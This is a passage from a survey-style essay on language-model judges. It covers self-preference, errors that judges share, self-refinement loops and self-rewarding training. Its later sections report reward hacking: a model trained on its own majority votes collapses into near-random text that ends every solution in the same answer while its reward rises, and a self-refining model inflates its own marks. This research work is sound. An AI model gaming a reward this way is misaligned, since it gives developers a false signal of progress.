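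A few of the surviving estimates are based on very little data. Qwen2.5-72B showed an excess of 20 points on competition maths, but it had got only 20 of the questions wrong. The excess might also arise because the judge believes the wrong answer, not because it wrote it, as with the model that both uses and approves a false rule of algebra. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only control responses that gave the same wrong answer as the judge's own. The results were similar, though noisier, so agreement on the final answer probably doesn't explain all of the excess.

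The part of the apparent self-preference that the control removes still harms a developer choosing among versions. A judge that votes for wrong answers half the time is a poor selector, even if it votes for another model's wrong answers just as often. But the remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting answers in a common style may reduce self-preference, while a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs an answer key or has to be replaced with a better judge.

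Correcting self-preference directly is also difficult. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested four "steering vectors", fixed sets of numbers added to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B while it judged news summaries. The vectors were meant to make the model less likely to wrongly favour its own summaries. Three of them reversed 97% of the votes in which it had wrongly preferred its own summary, but also reversed between 47% and 93% of the votes in which that preference was right.

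### A shared taste for model-written text

Judges may also favour text by models in general. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), five models and a person each described the same products, scientific papers and films. The same five models then judged pairs of descriptions, one by a person and one by a model. In Żatuchin's (2026) re-analysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, every judge preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, with individual judges choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time. People chose GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time.

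With five writers and the same five judges, it is possible to separate a taste for one's own text from a taste that all the judges share. Żatuchin models the share of choices that judge j gives to writer i as

share = average + appeal of writer i + leaning of judge j + own-model premium (if i = j) + error

The appeal term measures how much all the judges favour a writer's text, and the leaning term measures how much one judge favours model-written text of any kind. The own-model premium is how much more a model favours its own text than these two terms predict. Across the three datasets, the premium was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

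To see whether chance could produce such a premium, Żatuchin shuffled which judge counted as each writer's own model, in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of them gave a premium at least as large. In simulations, the test detected a true premium of five points 97% of the time, so a premium that large is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed one of two or three points. Żatuchin declares a competing interest, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses public data. It covers only GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all now old.

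These judges show no clear preference for their own model's text, but they can still be biased towards model-written text in general. If all of them overrate it, agreement between them is poor evidence of quality. The bias would still affect rankings in an archive that contains only model-written text, because it is stronger for some models' text than for others'. The judges chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions between 55% and 76% of the time, well below the range for GPT-4's. People also liked GPT-4's descriptions better than GPT-3.5's, but only by 36% to 29%. A newer version could therefore rise in the ranking partly because judge models favour its style, and a judge from another company might well favour it too.

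Familiarity may explain the shared taste. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A judge would then favour its own text because that text is predictable to it. Text from an older version of the same model is presumably predictable to it too.

### Human labels and newer judges

Results from more recent judges look less reassuring. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models judged the same pairs.

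Mikhailov and colleagues measure self-preference by taking how often a judge prefers answers from its own model or a related one, and subtracting how often people prefer those answers. They then subtract the same difference for six unrelated judges. For example, if people prefer a related model's answers 50% of the time, the related judge 65% and the unrelated judges 58%, the differences are 15 and 8 points, so the self-preference score is 7.

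In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with itself or a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, while Llama-3.3-70B marked its own down by 3.2. On average, the effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) and smallest for safety (1.7), so it was stronger on criteria that depend more on taste.

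The human labels affect this score less than they seem to. In the example, the human 50% appears in both differences and cancels out, leaving 65 − 58 = 7. The labels change the result only where the judges gave usable verdicts on different pairs. A positive score therefore means that a judge picks its relative's answers more often than unrelated judges do, which may or may not be more often than they deserve. The unrelated judges include Phi-4-mini, which failed to give a usable verdict more than a third of the time. If GPT-5 is better than these judges at spotting good answers, and its relative wrote good answers, GPT-5 could get a positive score without being biased towards its relative.

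### Why the conclusions differ

All these studies measure something called self-preference, but they compare the judge's vote with different things.

| Study | What the judge's vote for its own text is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | An even split and other models' votes, with no separate measure of quality | All three models favour their own summaries |
| Chen and colleagues | A three-model panel's votes on the same pairs | Large for small models, close to zero for many large ones |
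| Roytburg and colleagues | The same judge's votes for other models' losing answers | About 90% disappears, and the rest is mostly in larger models |
| Żatuchin | The vote expected from the text's general appeal and the judge's general leaning | +1.9 points, compatible with zero |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Human labels and six unrelated judges | +5 to +11 points in nine of twelve combinations |

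The tasks differ as well. In the experiment with products and films, the human and the model described the same item from the same facts, so a judge had little reason to agree with one description more than the other. A wrong exam answer, however, may be one that the judge would still give. Żatuchin makes this point about an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The own-model premium there was 14.8 points, but a passage that a model writes also repeats what the model would answer anyway, so the model could prefer the passage because it agrees with the content.

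Self-preference probably has at least two sources, familiar style and shared belief, and how much of it a study finds depends on which of these its task allows. It also varies a lot between models. Żatuchin cites Yang, Hu and others (2026), who tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. No standard correction would suit them all, so a developer has to measure the judge it uses.

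### A newer model judging its predecessors

No model in these studies chooses between its own answer and its predecessor's, which a search over older versions would require. The closest evidence comes from Mikhailov and colleagues, who pair a judge with an older model from the same company in eight of their twelve combinations.

| Judge | Older model | Self-preference score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
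| GPT-5 | GPT-4 (0613) | +11.0 (8.8 to 13.4) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 (3.9 to 6.7) |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 (0613) | −7.0 (−8.7 to −5.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 (5.3 to 10.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 (5.0 to 7.7) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-70B | +5.3 (3.7 to 7.0) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | +6.2 (4.5 to 8.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-70B | +5.2 (2.6 to 7.8) |

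In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured answers from an older model in its family more than unrelated judges did. Llama-3.3-70B favoured Llama-3-70B's answers but marked its own down. However, the Llama-3-70B answers were all in English and the Llama-3.3-70B answers were all in the other six languages. The comparison therefore can't show whether models prefer their predecessors' answers to their own, because the difference could come from language.

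Each instruction had one answer from each of five models, all from different developers, so an older model's answer was compared only with answers from other companies' models. A judge that overrates its predecessor in those comparisons might overrate itself even more, so we can't predict from these scores whether it would prefer its own answer or its predecessor's.

The data that Żatuchin re-analysed include one pair of older and newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each supported the other slightly less than predicted, by 2.2 points on average, but with only two such combinations per dataset, this difference is indistinguishable from zero. Two larger studies that Żatuchin cites found that judges favoured related models. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open models, never letting a judge score its own output, and found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp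 and colleagues used physicians' ratings as the reference for clinical answers and found that judges favoured related models by 6.6 points in the GPT line and 11.5 in the Gemma line. Together with the table, these results suggest that judges often, but not always, favour related models by several points.

Models can also become related through training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which a student model learns from data written by another model, and a judge related to that other model evaluates the student. The judge tends to favour the student, even though it may have written none of the text it is judging. The average leakage score was 23.6% when the judge itself had written the training data, and 19.3% when a model derived from the judge had written it using the same instructions. The score fell to 8.9% for different models in the same series,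 and to 2.8% for models from the same family but different series. The order of these scores is more informative than their sizes, which depend on how the paper defines the score.

This matters for self-training, because a model trained on its predecessor's answers is its predecessor's student. If the predecessor then serves as a fixed judge, it may favour this student over a version trained on better data from elsewhere. Part of the rise in score would then come from the student's similarity to the judge rather than from better answers.

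### How well judges age

Developers also train specialised judges, which can go out of date as the models they evaluate improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using weaker models to stand in for older ones and stronger models for newer ones. Nine models answered olympiad-style maths problems 20 times each. The four that got between 17% and 26% right formed the old group, and the five that got between 42% and 50% right formed the new group. This split mostly matched the order of release. They repeated the procedure on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas.

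Singh and colleagues trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, using either old or new answers and never the judge's own. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge imitates correct verdicts written by GPT-4o, direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts, and a combination of the two. Each test item consisted of a question, a right answer and a wrong one, and the judge had to pick the right answer whichever order the two appeared in. The same model wrote both answers, so the judge couldn't identify the right one from differences in style between models.

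Write J_old for a judge trained on old answers and J_new for one trained on new answers, and write Acc_old and Acc_new for accuracy on old and new answers. The main measures are

future-proofing = Acc_new(J_old) − Acc_old(J_old)

refresh advantage = Acc_new(J_new) − Acc_new(J_old)

backward compatibility = Acc_old(J_new) − Acc_old(J_old)

On the maths problems, future-proofing was negative for every judge and training method, meaning that judges trained on old answers did worse on new ones. Retraining on new answers always helped. With DPO, the refresh advantage was 7.6 percentage points for Mistral-24B and 4.3 for Ministral-8B. When training included imitation, judges trained on new answers did slightly worse than J_old on old answers. With DPO alone, they could do better than J_old. The results on MMLU-Pro were broadly similar.

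Each judge seems to do best on the kind of answer it trained on. Both groups answered the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the negative future-proofing, but it could partly reflect stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot. That can't be the whole explanation, because judges trained on new answers also did worse on old answers than on new ones, in all but one case on the maths problems. If new answers were simply harder to judge, these judges should have found the old ones easier. On the maths problems, the loss was smaller when new judges assessed old answers than when old judges assessed new ones.

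A developer can update an existing judge instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues also took three judges trained with DPO on old answers and trained them further on new ones. On new maths answers, two of the three nearly matched a judge trained only on new answers. On old answers, two of the three did better than a judge trained only on new ones.

Almost all the judges did better on new answers to questions from their training than on answers to questions outside it. The gap was widest for Mistral-24B, the largest judge. In a loop that reuses the same questions each round, a trained judge could therefore look more accurate than it would be on other questions.

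These results give some reason to have the newest judge score the whole archive, and to be wary of an old judge scoring new versions. But Singh and colleagues never compared an old model's answer with a new model's. A judge that is excellent at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones could still favour one version's style when comparing two versions. They also dropped any question on which a model's 20 answers were all right or all wrong, so the results mainly concern questions of medium difficulty for each model.

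### Errors that judges share

A developer worried about self-preference might use an unrelated judge, or several. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, adjusted for chance agreement. The adjustment matters because two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will give the same answer 82% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. Using this measure, the paper finds that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A model from another company can therefore benefit from much the same bias as a model related to the judge if it has learned the same errors.

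The judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested shared many errors. The five most accurate had an average Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.46 with each other but only 0.28 with people. A judge counts as wrong here if it disagreed with a single human annotator. When one of the five was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. In 57% of those cases, they picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie, which is a fairly mild mistake.

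A majority vote of the five judges did slightly worse than the best single judge, as one would expect if the judges share biases. If half the variance in their bias is common to all of them and the rest is independent, averaging five judges still leaves 60% of a single judge's bias variance, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%. Asking judges to explain their verdicts is no safeguard either, because an explanation can support a wrong verdict. When a judge's verdict was wrong, human readers given only its written explanation could work out what the verdict was 87% of the time.

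Shared errors could become a bigger problem as models improve. The average pair among all twelve judges had a kappa of about 0.3, and the five best judges agreed with each other more than that. But weaker judges give more random and unusable verdicts, which lowers agreement whatever their biases, so the difference is only weak evidence that biases become more alike as models improve.

Judges from the same family agreed with each other about as much as judges from different families, with one exception. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, an older and a newer version of the same model, had a kappa of 0.64. Using a panel of a model's own versions may therefore be little better than asking one version repeatedly.

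*Great Models Think Alike* also studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, and found that the gains depend heavily on the two models having different knowledge. This is a problem for using an older version to supervise a newer one, because the older version will usually have little knowledge that its successor lacks, except where later training has damaged an ability.

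## Models that judge and revise their own drafts

The judges discussed so far scored existing texts. In iterative self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticises and scores it, rewrites it using the criticism, and repeats, without changing its weights. A judge's bias can do more damage here because it influences the rewriting. If the judge overrates vivid adjectives, it will recommend more of them, and the next draft will include them.

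### Essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 personal essays from college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as author and judge in separate instances with different instructions. The judge marked each essay out of ten for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, three people with a background in the humanities marked each version using the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

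With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks started close to the human marks and then rose well above them. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human marks levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. GPT-4 also marked its own essays too generously, but the human marks were still rising in the later rounds, so its revisions seem to have produced some real improvement.

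GPT-3.5 inflated its marks only when it took part in the revision. When Pan and colleagues had it mark each essay without the conversation that had produced it, its marks stayed close to the human ones. A stable bias toward a kind of prose that people don't like would not explain this difference.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role could see one earlier round or three. When author and judge saw the same number, the judge's marks drifted away from the human ones, and further with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones was not statistically significant. It is unclear why matching contexts should matter so much, but they suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With so few essays, the lack of a significant gap is also only weak evidence that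 there was none. Marking the drafts in a fresh context is still an easy precaution, but if those marks guided the revisions, the author might learn to exploit them too.

### Translations

A fresh context won't help much if the judge can't do the task. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran ten rounds of refinement with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The model saw only the latest draft or feedback, and it accepted a revision only if it scored the revision higher. The main test was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25.

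Self-bias here means the model's average score for its own output minus the true score. A graduate student scored 50 of each model's Yoruba translations from before the first round of revision and 50 from after the tenth. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement for any of the three models.

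One sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first mistranslated this as healthy rats developing diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human marker gave the translation −11. Two revisions left this error in place and changed only the wording, for example from "he added" to "he elaborated". GPT-4 then gave the translation a perfect 0, but the human marker still gave it −11.

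Some of this growth in self-bias is the usual effect of selecting by score, since the loop kept a revision only when its score rose. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect without revision. When Mixtral picked the best of 32 of its own translations, its self-bias was 18.5, compared with 12.4 for a single translation. The growth in self-bias therefore matters less than the lack of improvement in quality.

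Xu and colleagues also found some evidence that models favor their own style. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations. The paraphrases were worse than the original translations, but all three models overrated them by more.

The models did improve on a task with a simple check. When asked to write a text that used about 30 given words, GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% by the fifth round. It then stopped improving, and its own estimate of the gain was much too high.

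### Revising or trying again

The computation used to revise an answer might be better used another way. For example, if answers are short enough to compare, the model can answer the question several times and return the most common one, which requires no judging.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this majority vote with Self-Refine, a widely used version of the revision loop. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 school maths questions and 150 competition questions. In Self-Refine, the model wrote an answer, then critiqued and revised it three times. Mirzaei counted every token generated during Self-Refine, including the critiques, and estimated how accurate a majority vote would be with the same number of tokens.

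| Model size and questions | One answer | Self-Refine | Majority vote at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, school | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion, competition | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3 billion, school | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3 billion, competition | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7 billion, school | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7 billion, competition | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

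Three rounds of revision gave exactly the same accuracy as a single answer in five of the six cases, and lower accuracy in the sixth. Mirzaei compared the majority vote with revision and two other methods in which the model inspects its own work, and the majority vote was more accurate in all 18 comparisons. Ten of the differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of methods tested on each model and question set, and two remained significant after a stricter correction across the whole study.

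One of those other methods is best-of-N without revision. Each model wrote eight answers and picked the one it thought most likely to be correct, and Mirzaei compared that pick with the most common of the eight. On competition maths, the model's pick scored 11.3 points lower than the most common answer for the smallest model and 17.3 points lower for the middle one. For the largest, the difference was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The smallest model picked the first answer in the list about three-quarters of the time. Larger models were thus better at choosing among their answers, but revision still did worse than taking the most common answer at 7 billion parameters.

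Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, in which the model retries only if it judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged its answers to all 300 questions correct, so it never retried.

These are small models from 2024, each method ran only once, and a more careful marking prompt might have done better. *CoRefine* (2026) makes the opposite claim for a loop that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop, reporting that the loop needs a quarter to half as much computation as a majority vote. But the vote always used all its attempts, even on easy questions, so some of the saving probably comes from stopping early, which a vote could do too.

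Training can make revision more useful. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) reused a model's earlier attempts as starting points for further practice. They favoured starting points from which repeated tries had given mixed results. The model was rewarded for how much each revision improved on the earlier attempt, as measured by an answer key or another automatic check. After training, the model revised its answers to new questions.

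Before training, 16 rounds of revision lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on competition maths by 0.4 points. Revision raised accuracy by 1.1 points after ordinary reinforcement learning and by 2.0 points after the full method. Final accuracy was 18.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 20.4% with the full method, and about half of that difference was already present in the first answers. Jiang and colleagues mainly compare their method with other ways of training, not with a vote among answers the model could have written instead of revising. Revision helped much more in machine-learning engineering, where the model's program ran and returned error messages, and added 9.1 points even after ordinary reinforcement learning.

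### Olympiad proofs

Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, since no two are worded alike. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had models check and repair their own solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. Then the same model, given a different prompt, checks the proof step by step and writes a bug report, which separates errors that break the argument from steps that need more justification. The model can also review the report for false alarms before it corrects the proof and checks it again. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five inspections, and rejects it if serious problems persist. The procedure can then start again with a new solution.

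The loop solved five of the six problems whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 filled every role. For the baseline, MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick the most promising one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

Huang and Yang don't report how much computation the loop used, so this is not a comparison at equal compute. Some of the improvement may come simply from more thinking, because Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt, and each later step gave it a new allowance. The evidence also differs, since human graders marked the baseline, whereas Huang and Yang offer the published proofs as evidence that the loop solved the problems.

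MathArena later ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university mathematics competition. The loop scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%. The two again used unequal amounts of compute, but Huang and Yang could not have tuned the loop to these problems, because the competition took place after the code was released.

Repeated inspection reduces random errors in judgment but does not correct a consistent bias. If an inspection misses a certain error one time in five, and the misses are independent, all five inspections will miss it only about once in 3,000 times. An error that the model always overlooks will pass all five. Huang and Yang observed that the inspector seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it missed them. All three models failed on the sixth problem, where Gemini's attempted proof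 relied on a false claim about how tiles can lie on a grid.

Revision may not be essential even for proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nomos, a system that achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Nomos generated solutions in parallel, scored them and consolidated them, but did not revise them in response to feedback. However, it used a model with additional training. DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further by training a verifier as well as the model that writes the proofs.

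### Tournaments of hypotheses

A careful reader can find a flaw in a proof, but a well-argued research hypothesis can still be false. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that ranks its own hypotheses in a tournament. Several agents built on Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses, review them and compare them in pairs through simulated scientific debates. Another agent refines the top-ranked hypotheses, and another looks for patterns in the debates and shares them with the other agents.

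The comparisons produce Elo ratings, a system originally developed for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one competitor will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a player with a 200-point lead has a predicted 76% chance. In the usual form of the system, A's rating changes after each match by K × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is A's predicted chance of winning, and K sets the size of the step. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A player therefore gains few points for beating a much weaker opponent and many for an upset.

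Gottweis and colleagues divided Co-Scientist's runs on 203 research goals into ten equal periods. The highest rating in each period and the average of the top ten both rose as the runs went on.

However, the ratings depend only on the judge's verdicts. Suppose each new version of a hypothesis only adds a sentence about its clinical importance, and the judge picks it over the previous version 64% of the time. Each version will settle about 100 points above the last. If the formula holds across the series, the tenth version will be about 900 points above the first, although the science is the same. Co-Scientist could drift in this way, because it refines the hypotheses that its judge prefers and gives the writers feedback on what won earlier debates. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not optimise Elo directly, but repeatedly building on the highest-rated hypotheses could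 have much the same effect.

A fixed opponent would make ratings from different rounds easier to compare. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) compares its hypotheses with the abstract of a real paper on the same question. But a language model decides which wins, so later hypotheses could beat the abstract by fitting that model's judgments without being better.

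Gottweis and colleagues also compared Elo with accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. This tests whether the judge gives higher ratings to correct answers, which is necessary for the tournament to work, but not whether it can rank ideas that nobody has tried. Even on these questions, the judge would have to beat a majority vote among the same answers to be worth using, and a judge failed to do this in Mirzaei's experiment with small models.

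Human experts' rankings only weakly support Co-Scientist. Experts ranked its output against that of three other models for 11 research goals they had set, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5, which would typically vary by about 0.3 with only 11 goals. Four language models ranked the outputs for 15 goals, and all put Co-Scientist first. The language models may share a preference that the experts don't, but the human sample is too small to tell.

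Laboratory results are a better outside measure. Four of eight drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. In another test, its top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a finding that researchers had not yet published. These results are evidence that the system can produce good hypotheses, but much weaker evidence that its ratings are accurate, because experts selected the drugs from its top suggestions, with no low-rated suggestions for comparison.

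Model judges' ratings can come fairly close to human ratings when the competitors are different models. *JudgeArena* (2026) used 2,000 comparisons to rate 20 models, and its default judge's ratings differed from human ratings by 54 points on average. A gap of that size changes a predicted 50% chance of winning to 58%. Hypotheses that one system produces by refining earlier ones are probably closer in quality than different models are, and therefore harder to rank.

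Research ideas also seem hard to judge in general. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three model judges with 25,139 expert ratings, and no judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on any criterion. If the expert ratings measured quality perfectly, then under the normal model described earlier, selection by such a judge would achieve at most about a third of the possible gain.

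Experts disagree with each other, which limits how high the correlation can go. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model's verdicts on pairs of research reports matched 68% of individual expert verdicts, while experts matched each other only 58% of the time. The comparison used just 50 human judgments, but it suggests that some of the apparent error in judging ideas is disagreement among experts.

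### What separates the successes from the failures

The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who repeated their translation experiment with a separate evaluator that could see a correct translation. The evaluator gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini the location, type and severity of each error, but no corrections. This time, all three models improved over five rounds. In the example with the diabetic mice, GPT-4 reached a human mark of −1 in two revisions. It could evidently fix the error once the error was pointed out, so it had failed earlier mainly because it judged its own draft poorly.

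Outside information helps with research ideas as well. In *Re-Search* (2026), three models were shown a known solution and scored each idea by how much of that solution it recovered. They agreed with the majority of human annotators on 91.2% of 498 pairs. Recognising a known solution is much easier than predicting whether a new idea will work, and a system looking for new ideas has no known solution to consult.

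Without outside information, the judge needs something in the draft that it can check. Careful reading is enough to find a missing word or an invalid step in a proof, but finding a mistranslation requires knowing the language well. In the olympiad loop, the judge is also prompted to list specific faults, which the model can then examine and reject, whereas an overall mark for style gives it little to verify. Even when checking works, taking a vote among several answers or making a fresh attempt may be a better use of the computation.

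Model strength probably matters too. In the translation experiment, self-bias levelled off after five rounds for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 but kept growing for the two smaller versions. The essay and translation experiments used models no newer than GPT-4 and early Gemini, while Huang and Yang used much stronger ones. The difference between the essay and proof results could therefore come from the task, the model or both, and separating these effects would require rerunning the essay experiment with current models and human markers.

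## Models trained on their own judgments

When a model misjudges a draft, the mistake spoils one piece of work. If the developer also trains the model on its verdicts, the mistake can affect its answers to every later question, as well as its later verdicts.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, described the loop that much of the later work starts from. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer. Each round then went as follows:

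1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The current model marks each answer out of five. It does this three times, and the average counts.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest marks form a preference pair, unless their marks are equal.
5. The current model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the result is the current model for the next round.

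Yuan and colleagues hoped that this changing judge would improve along with the answers. People influenced the judge only at the start, when the researchers discarded marking examples that ranked the answers differently from human annotators. The researchers also used another model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and help decide when to stop training.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round of self-rewarding and to 20.4% after the second. GPT-4 did not mark the answers used in training, so the model did more than learn to fit its own judgments. But GPT-4 may share some of the model's preferences. One of the five marks an answer could earn in training required it to be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective" and well organised, so the training directly rewarded a style that other model judges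 might also favour. The win rate did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

It is less clear that the judge improves. Yuan and colleagues reported that it did, but *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) found no steady gain in a self-rewarding model over four rounds. The judge agreed with people on 63.0% of comparisons after the first round, then 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%.

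The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that if the judge stops improving, so does its feedback, and the model starts to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Meta-Rewarding therefore trains the judge as well, using a "meta-judge" that evaluates the judge's evaluations. But the same model plays all three roles, so a false rule of algebra could appear in an answer and be accepted by both the judge and the meta-judge.

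Small models also struggle with marking out of five. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested eight small instruction-tuned models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. When the models marked each answer out of five, they gave the better one a higher mark between 17% and 50% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so most of the failures were probably ties. When they were instead asked whether an answer was suitable, and the probability of "Yes" was used as the score, accuracy was between 60% and 78%. The prompts for this method were carefully selected, which may have inflated its accuracy. The self-rewarding loop discards ties, so coarse marks mostly waste data rather than teach the model something false.

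### Rewarding agreement

On questions with short answers, a model can be trained without marks by rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Shafayat and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that ended in the most common answer got a reward of 1, and the others got 0. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model repeated the process on the next batch of problems.

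Suppose 12 of the 32 solutions give the answer 14, eight give 15, and the rest give various other answers. The solutions that give 14 get the reward. If 14 is correct, training pushes accuracy on this problem from 37.5% towards 100%. If 15 is correct, accuracy falls from 25% towards zero. The method can therefore raise average accuracy if the most common answer is right often enough, even though it makes the model worse on some problems.

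Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on three sets of problems, using its own votes in place of an answer key, and tested it on recent competition problems from outside those sets. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy. With two of the sets, MATH and a collection of older AIME competition problems, the peak matched the best accuracy from training on the true answers, within statistical uncertainty.

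As in Song and colleagues' experiments, part of the early gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Training on true answers also teaches this format. Shafayat and colleagues used only one model, which already specialised in mathematics.

The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy again rose about as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept producing slow gains. The peak was still about 75% of the final performance with true answers.

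During the collapse, the model's reward suddenly jumped, and so did its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how differently the two models write. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

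Ending every solution to every problem in "1" maximizes the reward, because every solution then agrees with the majority. A developer who watched only the self-assigned reward would think that training had suddenly started to work much better. Training on MATH led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the problems, so easier problems delayed the failure but did not prevent it.

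Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without answers, and then tested it on the same problems. The model did not collapse. It soon settled on one answer to nearly every problem, which left little to reward. Accuracy stayed high, but the gains over a majority vote by the original model were small. The researchers suspect that a large supply of fresh problems keeps pushing the model to become more consistent until it finds the shortcut.

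A self-reward can contain even less of a check. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

reward(y) = log π_t(y | x)

where π_t(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to the answer. This is close to the rating in Huang and colleagues' analysis of sharpening, and it raises accuracy only under the same condition, that likelier answers are better.

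### An answer key from an older checkpoint

The collapse depends on the labels changing with the model. Shafayat and colleagues therefore fixed the labels before training. They sampled several answers to each problem from the original model and used the most common one as the label throughout. Training became much more stable, and the model was about as accurate as the one that kept updating its own labels.

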